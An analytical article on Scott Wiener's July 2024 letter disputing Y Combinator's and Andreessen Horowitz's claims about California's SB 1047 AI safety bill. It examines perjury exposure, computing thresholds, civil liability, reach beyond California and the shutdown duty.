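# Scott Wiener's July 2024 letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator on SB 1047

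## The bill and the campaign against it, February to June 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Local News Matters reported that, of the dozens of AI bills before the legislature in 2024, none drew more hostility from large technology companies, founders and investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator (YC) were especially vocal opponents. In a letter about the bill, a16z said it had holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms. YC, which is in Wiener's district, has funded and advised startups including Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash.

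On 1 July 2024 Wiener answered both firms in a public letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He disputed what they had been telling startup founders about the bill, chiefly that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their models and that the law would cover startups. He also asked for detailed amendments, which he said neither firm had sent. Legislators rewrote much of the bill during the exchange, so the dates matter when judging it.

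### The bill as of 20 June

When Wiener wrote his letter, the current version of the bill was dated 20 June, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists between the amendments of 5 June and 3 July. This version incorporated extensive changes that staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had proposed for a hearing on 18 June. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript. The staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), gives the clearest summary of the amended bill.

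The bill's purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models more powerful than any that then existed. It applied to "covered models", which in broad terms meant those that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. The catastrophes in question had a name, "critical harm", and a definition with four parts:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
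- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same toll from a model that acts on its own in ways that would be a serious or violent felony for a human with the requisite intent;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Harm from information that a model gave out did not count if the public could already get that information elsewhere.

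Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of any derivatives the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that named the tests it planned to run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release.

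After releasing a model, a developer would have to submit an annual certification of compliance, signed by a senior officer under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. From January 2028, they would need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model.

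The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction, damages or a shutdown order where harm had occurred or was imminent. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill would also protect whistleblowers, require operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for startups and academics.

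Committee staff supported these requirements, calling them "not onerous" and blaming some of the uproar on misconception, so their doubts about one provision carry more weight. The original developer would stay responsible for versions of its model that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on new data), up to a limit of nearly a third of the computing power used to train the smallest covered model. Far smaller amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Staff questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety across that whole range, writing that it was "not clear that this is possible". Their remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division revise the limit from 2027.

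### The Senate vote and Wiener's May letter

Wiener had published an outline of the bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced it, to collect comments. Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from the start, but the Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May 2024.

Startup founders began to organize only that month, but prison was already a theme of the campaign against the bill. Around the beginning of May, From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, quoted a Senate committee's estimate that counties would spend "hundreds of thousands of dollars" on extra incarceration because the bill expanded felony perjury. The estimate covered the cost of jailing people who lied to the state. It was not evidence that honest developers would be jailed, but it gave warnings about prison an official-looking source.

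Wiener (2024) replied the day before the vote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He denied that the bill banned any model, required a license or threatened anyone with prison for training or releasing a model. The only criminal penalties, he wrote, were for perjury, which he described as "intentionally lying to the government." He listed harsher ideas he had rejected: automatic liability for damage, a state license before release, and a right for any member of the public to sue. He acknowledged critics' good-faith worry that the bill's current wording might burden smaller developers and academics, and said he was considering changes to the definitions. At this point, he assured startups that the "vast majority" of them would be outside the bill.

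A town hall followed on 30 May, and by 5 June the bill had its $100 million floor, but opposition kept growing. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) carried what is probably the most careful version of the perjury complaint, from Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund. Lengerich argued that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but developers would be swearing to a forecast about a general-purpose technology, and a judge and jury might read that forecast very differently ten years later. The early June text did invite such forecasts by offering a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill's duties to developers who certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The privacy committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for a judgment about a model that did not yet exist, and it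 removed the exemption on 18 June.

### Andreessen Horowitz's Q&A

The next day a16z published an edited podcast conversation with one of its general partners, Anjney Midha. It ended with advice to fight the bill by reading it, calling your Assembly member and posting about it online.

Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, described the risk of jail differently from the firm's unsigned introduction to the piece. According to the introduction, a developer could be jailed for perjury for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new agency, so the offense would be making a false statement. Midha, discussing liability for what other people do with a model, said that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin just to advance the state of the art". A founder who heard only Midha's remark could easily conclude that building the model was the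 crime.

Other parts of the Q&A were out of date or overstated. According to the introduction, developers would have to certify before training that a model had no hazardous capabilities and also put safeguards in place. Under the text of 5 June, still in print that day, a developer could either claim the exemption through that certification or adopt the safeguards. The bill required reasonable assurance, which both the old text and the new one defined as less than full or practical certainty. Midha, however, said developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for harm, which would be an impossible standard.

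Midha also made a policy argument for "zero liability at the model layer." He saw models as neutral tools, like databases. He argued that they may let attackers work faster and at larger scale, but that the attacks themselves (phishing, deepfakes, misinformation) are not new, so the law should go after malicious users and the government should pay for AI defenses. He compared holding a developer responsible for a model that somebody else has modified to holding a carmaker liable for accidents in cars that their drivers have altered. The committee staff's own doubts about fine-tuning lend that comparison some support. Midha and the bill's supporters mainly disagreed about whether future models will give attackers new capabilities. He thought it highly unlikely that a model would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. Wiener conceded in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that existing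 models had no such capabilities and that perhaps none ever would, but he wanted developers to test for them. Punishing the culprit afterwards would be an inadequate response to a harm such as a pandemic.

Midha's second argument was that any fixed threshold of computing power becomes outdated. Algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, so a much smaller training run will soon match what takes a huge one today. This is a good point, but he wrongly concluded that the threshold would cover more and more small developers. A model that needs less computing power would fall below it. Cheaper computing would let more developers reach the required number of operations, but the bill would not apply to them once their costs dropped under $100 million. Staff on the privacy committee had worried that the threshold could become too low or too high, so they let the Division update the operation count.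 Midha also asked whether salaries and data would count toward the $100 million. They would not, because the bill counted only computing power, at cloud prices.

His interviewer went further and suggested that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s had enough computing power for the bill to treat it as a national security threat. Midha called this "a great historical example." But the bill's threshold was based on the total number of operations in a training run, not on a computer's speed. A computer performing a trillion operations a second, far more than any desktop machine of that decade could manage, would take about three million years to reach the threshold.

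Critics also said the bill would favor large companies. Midha called it a "regressive tax on AI innovation", arguing that large companies have lawyers and lobbyists who can shape vague definitions to suit them, while startups, academics and open-source projects do not. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the privacy committee that the bill would entrench the biggest developers. Fixed compliance costs do usually weigh more on small firms, but these would fall only on developers of covered models. Google and Meta were also writing to lawmakers against the bill, which is some evidence against Midha's charge of "blatant regulatory capture", though a big company can oppose a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals more.

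### Y Combinator's letter and a16z's open letter

YC took no public position until 21 June, when Politico's California newsletter first reported its letter. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) names the recipients as Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's judiciary and privacy committees. Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) adds Wiener. More than 140 founders of AI startups signed the letter. Luther Lowe, YC's head of public policy, said it had "bubbled up from our community of founders in less than 48 hours". If so, the founders began it around 19 June, before the amended bill was in print.

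Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the passage that angered Wiener most. YC argued that the people who abuse a language model should answer for the misuse, not the company that built it, because developers often cannot foresee every use. It said the perjury penalty meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", which it called "a standard of product liability no other product in the world suffers from." YC's version omits the false statement mentioned in a16z's introduction and replaces it with a failure of foresight. Wiener objected at once, telling Politico, "This is not a bill that's going to send anyone to prison."

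The rest of the letter resembled Midha's case. YC acknowledged the amendments so far but still had four core concerns, which ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists. The first was liability. The second was the threshold, which YC expected to become arbitrary as the technology advanced. YC added that companies outside California would be "free from this burden", which would give developers a reason to leave. The third was the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", which YC said "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". The fourth was wording that YC considered so vague that it would be "fodder for judges to interpret however they like". YC asked for a "more balanced approach" that would burden AI no more heavily than earlier technologies.

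a16z followed with an open letter of its own, which Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, dates to a week before Wiener's reply. The firm warned that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and on "the small business entrepreneurship that makes California what it is today." It also put up a website against the bill.

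The two firms' worry about small companies is most plausible when it concerns open source models. Hardly any startups were going to spend $100 million training a model, but many build their products on models that larger companies give away. Opponents told Bloomberg Law that a company like Meta might stop giving models away if it were held responsible for what others did with them. A startup could then lose the model it depended on, even though the bill placed no duties on the startup itself. This argument depends on a guess about how Meta would react, but not on anyone going to jail.

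## The letter of 1 July 2024 and the claim that developers could be jailed

Wiener addressed his letter to the leadership of both firms and grouped his corrections under four headings. Three began with "False claim" and covered the assertions that the bill would jail developers for failing to anticipate misuse, create new liability for startups, and drive companies out of California. The fourth, more mildly worded, covered "inaccurate claims" about particular provisions, such as the computing power threshold and the "kill switch".

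The letter is courteous in places and angry in others. Wiener called YC and a16z "respected, talented organizations" and said he appreciated many of the points a16z had raised. He also called YC's statement about jail "categorically false — and, frankly, irresponsible" and "a scare tactic" meant to convince founders that they would go to jail if something went wrong with a model. He asked for amendments at the start, again when addressing each firm separately, and again when responding to the complaint about vague wording. He wrote that YC was among the first groups he had approached in 2023 and that he was still waiting for its detailed feedback.

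Wiener was less fair when he wrote that neither firm had indicated how else to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a16z's Midha had proposed going after malicious users and spending more on AI defenses. Wiener did use the word "realistic", and he could reasonably reply that Midha's proposal was not a realistic alternative.

### What an officer would have certified

YC's sentence about jail came from a passage on civil liability. Geek News Central reprinted part of that passage under the heading "Liability and regulation that is unusual in its burdens". The passage moves straight from liability for misuse to jail, which confuses two kinds of law. A court can make a company pay for harm it should have foreseen, whereas perjury depends on what a person stated and what they knew at the time.

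Wiener's answer relied on this distinction. Perjury, he wrote, requires "knowingly making a false statement under oath", whether on a tax return or an application for a driver's license. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he added, and neither are wrong predictions about a model's performance or harms that result from the model. His examples make the matter look simpler than it was, because taxpayers mostly report facts they have or can look up, while the bill would also have required developers to judge what a model might do.

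Two clauses in the amended text, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed with its analysis, required certifications under penalty of perjury. The first required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a certification every year for as long as the model stayed in commercial or public use. The second required the developer to certify compliance within 30 days of first releasing a model. The law firm Orrick (2024) still listed this second certification in its summary of the bill on 19 July.

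The annual certificate had to contain:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable", with the outcome of the assessment made before release;
- an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol, even if the developer followed it, would not prevent those harms;
- an account of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the tests performed and contact details for any outside parties the officer had relied on;
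- from 2028, the outside auditor's certificate.

The safety protocol and the 72-hour incident reports also went to the state, but the clauses requiring them did not mention perjury. YC's phrase "AI software developers" was misleading about who was at risk of prosecution, because it ordinarily means engineers. A "developer" in the bill was whoever trained the model, normally a company, and the person at risk was the executive who signed on its behalf.

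The second item on the list also weakens YC's claim. The officer had to say how the protocol might fail, so the certificate was not a guarantee that nothing would go wrong.

The June amendments had already removed the most speculative of the certificates under penalty of perjury, the one for the "limited duty exemption", along with a safe harbor for good-faith errors. Under that safe harbor, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

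This loss was limited, because the safe harbor excused a breach of the bill's own duties, not perjury, and protected only developers who had claimed the exemption. But the certification clauses no longer mentioned honest mistakes, so Wiener's assurance now depended on California's general law of perjury.

### California perjury law and three cases

Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person commits perjury by willfully stating as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material matter that he or she knows to be false. One person's testimony contradicting the statement is not enough on its own to convict, so a prosecutor relying on a whistleblower would need further evidence, such as test logs. Section 126 sets the sentence at two, three or four years. Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, cited the four-year maximum when disputing Wiener's claim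 that nobody would go to prison.

SB 1047 would not have changed this definition or what a prosecutor had to prove. The Legislative Counsel's digest of the April version, which LegiPlex reproduces, describes the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury", but the bill would have done so only by adding new documents that people would sign under penalty of perjury.

California's standard jury instruction on perjury, CALCRIM No. 2640, requires proof that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to make a false statement. A defendant who believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. The California Supreme Court recognized this defense in 1898, in *People v. Von Tiedeman*.

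The critics have a stronger argument in section 125, which treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement of something one knows to be false. Read alone, this could alarm anyone who had to certify the safety of a new AI model, because nobody knows for certain what such a model can do. But the jury instruction accommodates both rules, and honest belief remains a defense. The section seems to fit people who vouch for something while aware that they have no idea whether it is true much better than it fits people who form a view, state it and turn out to be wrong.

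Suppose that a chief technology officer reads the test results for a new model, concludes that it would give little help in making a biological weapon, and certifies this conclusion. A year later, a terrorist group uses the model to make one. Even if the officer's reasoning was careless, this is not perjury, because perjury requires knowing that the statement is false and the officer believed it when signing. The Attorney General might still sue the company over inadequate safeguards. YC was wrong to claim that a developer could be jailed in this situation.

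By contrast, an officer would commit perjury by certifying that the tests had found nothing serious when they had shown that the model could help to disable a power grid. Wiener never suggested otherwise. The certificate had to give the outcome of the assessment, so the officer would be knowingly lying about something the state plainly needed to know. Leaving out a minor or ambiguous result would be harder to prosecute, because the prosecutor would have to show that the omission made a statement in the certificate false and that the falsehood was material.

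The hardest case is an officer who signs without checking anything. Much then depends on what the officer writes in the required account of the verification process. An officer who described a review that never took place would simply be lying. One who wrote, truthfully, that the head of safety had vouched for the company's compliance would have disclosed the basis for the statement, and a prosecutor would have a weak case. Section 125 could apply to an officer who certified compliance without qualification while aware of not knowing whether the company complied. A prosecutor might then win without proving that the officer knew of any violation. Wiener's phrase "an intentional lie" is a little too narrow for that case, although the officer would still have been dishonest about how much he or she knew.

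A determined critic could take section 125 further, because compliance itself depended on judgments, such as whether a protocol gave "reasonable assurance" and whether the remaining risk was "unreasonable". An officer could hardly know that such judgments were true, even if he believed them. The Frontier Model Division would have prescribed the format of the annual certificate, and a form with a bare statement of compliance would have left less room for qualifications. Honest belief would still have been a defense, but an officer might have had to persuade a jury of it. This risk looks small, and one sentence in the bill protecting good-faith judgments would have reduced it further.

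### The reply from Andreessen Horowitz and other objections

a16z (2024) answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He rejected what he called Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers" and replied under seven headings, one of which dealt with perjury. He did not defend YC's claim. He accepted that Wiener was "generally correct that perjury requires purposeful conduct", and argued that the threat of prosecution would do harm anyway.

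Ramaswamy corrected Wiener on one point of law, writing that the standard is "willfulness" and not intentionality. He explained willfulness as a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. This makes less difference than the letter implies, because a defendant in a perjury case must know that the statement is false. An officer who willingly signs a certificate but believes what it says does not meet that test. Ramaswamy did not cite section 125, which would have been a better authority for a16z.

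His main argument was that the certificate required statements too imprecise to swear to. Officers would have to decide which risks to include and how to describe them, and they might face prosecution if they left out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood". He was right about the imprecision, since two competent people could read the same test results and describe the "magnitude" of the harms that a model might cause very differently. But it does not follow that officers might be prosecuted for such omissions. The bill referred to harms that a model may *reasonably* cause or enable, which gave officers grounds to leave out remote ones, and an officer who had never thought of a danger could not have lied about it.

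Ramaswamy's prediction about how companies would respond is more persuasive, because fear can change behavior even when a conviction is unlikely. He wrote that lawyers would advise their clients to list every risk they could think of, making the certificates less informative. He compared this to other systems of compulsory disclosure and cited a 2021 study of financial reporting, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The study lends some support to the worry about long documents, but it concerned information overload among people who read company accounts, so it cannot show that a penalty for perjury would lead companies to pad their certificates. The Division could also have discouraged padding through the format it prescribed. But a nervous executive would risk very little by filing a long list of unlikely disasters, and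 it is easy to imagine companies doing so.

Ramaswamy also wrote that, to a16z's knowledge, no government had ever required software developers to certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury "even before those products are made commercially available". This description of the bill was out of date. The certificate for the limited duty exemption had been due before training, but the June amendments removed it, and the two remaining certificates were due after a model was in use.

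Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, made a similar objection in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. He wrote that even leading researchers are unsure what harms models might cause, and questioned how a team of developers could work this out and declare it under penalty of perjury. A truthful certificate could have said that the evidence was uncertain, which partly answers his objection. Ng noted that developers might protect themselves by relying on expert advice, because this would help show that they "had no intent to lie". But he objected to the expense of that advice, and he expected some developers to avoid the problem by not releasing advanced models.

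Like Lengerich, Ng worried that a jury might decide years later that safeguards which had once seemed sensible were not "reasonable". That is a fair worry about the bill's civil penalties, since a court would have had to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable. The worry is weaker for perjury, which depends on what the officer believed when signing the certificate, regardless of how opinion about AI changes before a trial.

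Chamber of Progress went further than Ng or Ramaswamy. It wrote that developers would have to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone using their tool, and could be charged with perjury if they failed to. This repeats YC's mistake and also replaces the harms a model may reasonably cause with all the harms anyone can conceive of.

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published by the think tank Brookings on 27 September, largely agreed with Wiener about YC's claim and counted it among the four most significant misrepresentations of the bill. It quoted the rule that a defendant must have "willfully" stated that information was true while knowing it was false. It added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, and that the penalty mostly serves to stress the need for truthful statements.

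The rarity of convictions suggests that a developer was unlikely to be convicted, but it does not settle whether the penalty was a good idea. Brookings treated that question separately. It reported a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause as a weapon, but also suggested that harms on this scale might justify criminal liability for deliberate lies. It did not discuss section 125. By then, the issue was moot for SB 1047 because legislators had replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, as Fortune (2024) had reported in August.

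### The disputed quotations

Wiener quoted YC's sentence about jail accurately. His use of a16z's words is more open to question. He called a line about the bill imposing "civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers" misleading because it suggested that the bill covered startups.

The interviewer, not Midha, spoke the words in the Q&A of 19 June. In the podcast episode of 6 June, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Midha appeared with Derrick Harris, the firm's venture editor. The firm published the Q&A with the interviewer's lines labelled "a16z", so Wiener was entitled to attribute them to the firm.

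The problem is Wiener's interpretation of the quoted sentence, which mentions "model developers" and not startups. In the next sentence, the interviewer referred to developers who "build a model that's covered by this bill". The quoted sentence was also literally true, since the bill did impose criminal liability in cases of perjury. Wiener would have had a stronger example in the answer from Midha, who began by condemning criminal liability for what "downstream users" do and ended by talking about startup founders risking jail.

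*Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical account of a16z's campaign, repeated Wiener's complaint and added that the firm had not mentioned that the liability applied only to people who intentionally lie to the government. That is true of the interviewer's sentence but not quite true of the whole piece, whose introduction linked jail to "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" without saying that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate.

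Ramaswamy replied that the concern a16z had "expressed publicly", and Wiener had called misleading, was that the bill would impose civil and sometimes criminal liability "on startups and their founders". He gave no source for the phrase about startups, which appears in neither the Q&A nor Wiener's letter, though a16z may have used it in its campaign on social media and through a website. The phrase made a16z's claim broader than the one Wiener had quoted. The interviewer had correctly said that developers of covered models could face criminal liability, but Ramaswamy's version was correct only if those developers would include startups.

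## Whether startups were covered, and the letter's other corrections

SB 1047 had no exemption for startups. Its duties did not depend on a company's age, size or revenue, so a startup that trained a large enough model would have had the same obligations as Google. When Wiener told the two firms that "startups aren't covered by the bill", he was in effect predicting that no startup would train a model that large.

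### The two routes to coverage

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July, gave two ways for a model to be covered, both unchanged from June. A developer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, or fine-tune an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at any cost. For the $100 million test, the developer had to estimate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, so a company with its own chips or a large discount would have used the same prices as everyone else.

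*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* states the bill's coverage test in two ways. Wiener first wrote that a developer must either spend over $100 million on training a model or "use massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". Later, when discussing liability, he wrote that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", which misstates the bill by leaving out fine-tuning. Committee staff used this shorthand in their synopsis, as did Lovely when criticizing a16z's campaign.

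The thresholds rule out YC's suggestion that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or "even pedestrian software". a16z's chief legal officer, Ramaswamy, similarly complained that the definition of artificial intelligence relied on undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". The definition is broad enough that a spam filter might meet it, but the thresholds would exclude one because nobody spends $100 million on computing power to train a spam filter. Wiener also told YC that the bill did not use the term "frontier model". The phrase did appear in the name of the Frontier Model Division, which the bill would have set up, but he was right that no developer's duties depended on it.

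### What the thresholds would have cost

These estimates assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reasonable round figures for a top Nvidia chip in 2024. At that speed, training with 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows the cost of reaching each threshold at $2 an hour and at a tenth of that price.

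| Route | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $0.20 an hour | In scope at $0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | $13.9 million | No |
| Fine-tuning a covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations | 21 million | $42 million | $4.2 million | Yes |

Falling prices would have taken training runs of 10^26 operations out of the bill's coverage, because below $1.44 an hour they would have cost less than $100 million. At 20 cents an hour, a developer would have needed about 7 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

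Fine-tuning had no such protection. The bill calculated a model's cost using prices from when its training began, so a model that cost $139 million would have remained covered after chips became cheap. A startup could then have fine-tuned it heavily enough, for a few million dollars, to become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that entailed.

In mid-2024 this was a distant worry, because a startup would have had to use as much computing power for fine-tuning as Google or Meta used to build a flagship model. a16z counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Ramaswamy wrongly presented the three as examples of models over the bill's threshold. Their developers had trained them from scratch, and the threshold for that was 10^26. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had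 reached it, so there was not yet a released covered model to fine-tune.

The Frontier Model Division could have made startups more likely to be covered, because from 2027 it would have set both of the bill's computing thresholds. Ramaswamy wrongly complained that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on this power. The amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June required the Division to take account of technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models posing the greatest risk. The Division also had to consider input from academics, industry and the open-source community, and it could not change the $100 million minimum.

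But that minimum protected only companies that trained models from scratch. Staff had given a reason to lower the fine-tuning count. OpenAI had said that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion, according to leaked specifications. A regulator persuaded by this comparison might have cut the count sharply, and any cut would have made more of the companies that fine-tune large models developers under the bill. Ramaswamy did not make this argument, the strongest available to him, and warned only in general terms that the Division might extend its reach to startups.

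### Andreessen Horowitz's case that startups were covered

Ramaswamy's broadest claim was that the bill would apply to everyone who modified a covered model, however they did it. He relied on the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies that somebody had altered, even slightly, without fine-tuning.

The bill gave duties to the "developer", meaning a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or through enough fine-tuning to create a new one. Making a derivative did not by itself bring any duties. If a startup had connected a covered model to its own medical database, or fine-tuned it on a few thousand legal contracts, it would have made a derivative. The startup would have had no duties under the bill, and the company that trained the original model would have remained responsible for the derivative's safety.

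Brookings also concluded that a16z had misconstrued the word "developer". As an example, it quoted a16z's statement that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", but on 2 August that statement was correct for anyone who reached the operation count. Legislators added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning only later that month.

Ramaswamy also wrote that even early-stage AI startups "routinely" had training costs above $100 million, citing the many startups, including several funded by a16z, that had raised well over that amount. Money raised is a poor measure of training costs because it also pays for salaries, data, failed experiments and the computers that serve customers, and it may be spread over several models. The bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train one model, and that training also had to exceed 10^26 operations. If no company had released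 a model above that threshold by July 2024, startups were unlikely to be training such models routinely.

His forecast that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year" had a similar weakness. It relied on an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. That growth came from companies spending more on larger runs, which does not mean that small companies would soon do the same. He also cited Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and export controls from the 1990s that would now classify a smartphone as a supercomputer. Unlike the bill's test for training, those controls had no minimum price.

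Still, a startup could raise enough money to cross the bill's threshold. Developers seldom publish how much computing power they use, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, passed 10^26 operations with Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. xAI was less than two years old and had raised billions of dollars, some of it from a16z. If xAI counts as a startup, which is debatable, Wiener's flat statement that startups were outside the bill would have been false within eight months of his letter. But xAI bore little resemblance to the small companies that a16z and YC said they were defending.

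### Civil liability

Wiener's second correction was that SB 1047 created no new liability for startups. He wrote that people harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer under tort law, the general law on compensation for injury. He called liability under the bill "profoundly smaller and more narrow", because only the Attorney General could sue and only over covered models.

Ramaswamy replied that tort law applies to software developers less often than this implies. A contract usually governs the use of software, and he cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, on the rule that a contract can bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule would matter to a business that lost money because its AI product performed badly, but it matters much less for the harms in SB 1047. Someone injured by a biological weapon has suffered more than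 economic loss, and probably has no contract with the company whose model was used to help make the weapon.

Wiener's claims about the bill's civil penalties, which have no equivalent in tort law, were better supported. The committee's summary had based the penalties on the cost of development excluding labor, but the 20 June text used the cost of computing power alone. For the $139 million model in the example, the maximum would have been about $14 million for a first violation (10 percent) and $42 million for later ones (30 percent). The bill also left every existing remedy in place, so any liability it created would have added to the liability Wiener described. He was right that most startups would not have faced this added liability, but wrong to suggest that it would hardly matter to a covered developer.

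Wiener's account of when the Attorney General could sue was further from the bill's text. He wrote that the Attorney General could do so "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate a model or reduce the risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs."

The 3 July version of the bill shows the June wording of section 22606 as deleted text. Under that wording, the Attorney General could sue on finding that a person "is violating this chapter". A court could grant an injunction or order the deletion of a model only in response to death, bodily harm, harm to property, theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The paragraph on civil penalties had no such condition. From 2026, when penalties would have become available, the state could have sought one from a developer that released a model without assessing it, even if nobody was harmed. An injunction did not require a catastrophe either, since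 an imminent threat was enough.

The amendments of 3 July rewrote the section to make it unlawful for a developer to fail to comply with any of its safety duties. They extended the requirement of harm or imminent danger to shutdown orders, but still not to penalties. Brookings likewise says that, until the August amendments, the Attorney General could sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener's description is much closer to the August bill than to the version he was defending.

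Ramaswamy identified one way enforcement could have hurt startups that were not developers themselves. If the state forced a company to shut down a covered model, businesses that relied on it might "suddenly lose access". He wrote that the Attorney General could give this order. Only a court could have done so, but the effect on those businesses would have been the same. However, the 3 July text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to somebody else in exchange for access to a developer's products, so a large lab could not have used its terms of service to make startups pay its fines.

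### Companies outside California

YC complained that the bill would not cover companies outside California. Wiener answered that it applied to any developer "doing business in California", as the state's privacy laws do.

Neither statement matches the text. The bill defined a "person" as any individual, company or other nongovernmental organization, and did not specify where a developer had to be located or whether it had to do business in the state. California's main privacy law includes a doing-business test. SB 1047 did not, although adding a single sentence would have made Wiener's claim true.

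a16z noticed the omission. Ramaswamy argued that, because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders, developers could avoid the bill by moving. That presumption would have helped them less than he suggested. A developer in Texas that offers a model to Californians is doing something in California, and the bill regulated the release of models as well as their training. The duties that applied before training would have been harder to enforce against a lab that did all of its training elsewhere.

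Ramaswamy also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, citing *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California won that case in 2023, when the US Supreme Court let stand its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever they were raised. The case partly supports his argument, because a majority of the justices preserved the test he wanted courts to apply, which weighs a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. But the outcome is discouraging for companies that want to sell in California without following its rules.

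Both sides relied mostly on general evidence about the technology industry to argue about whether companies would leave California. Wiener pointed to San Francisco's recovery after predictions that Miami and Austin would replace it. Ramaswamy replied that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Tesla and other companies had moved their headquarters to Texas. Rents, taxes and interest rates could explain much of this, and none of this evidence separates out the effect of a safety law.

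Wiener had said that no lab would give up California, the world's fifth largest economy. Ramaswamy's better evidence against this was that Apple and Meta had just announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union, which is a larger market. The parallel is loose because Apple's concern was a competition law, but it does show that companies sometimes withhold products even from a big market.

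### Full shutdown and open models

Critics of the "full shutdown" duty said it would make open models impossible, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener replied that the duty had never extended to derivatives outside the developer's control. He added that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession.

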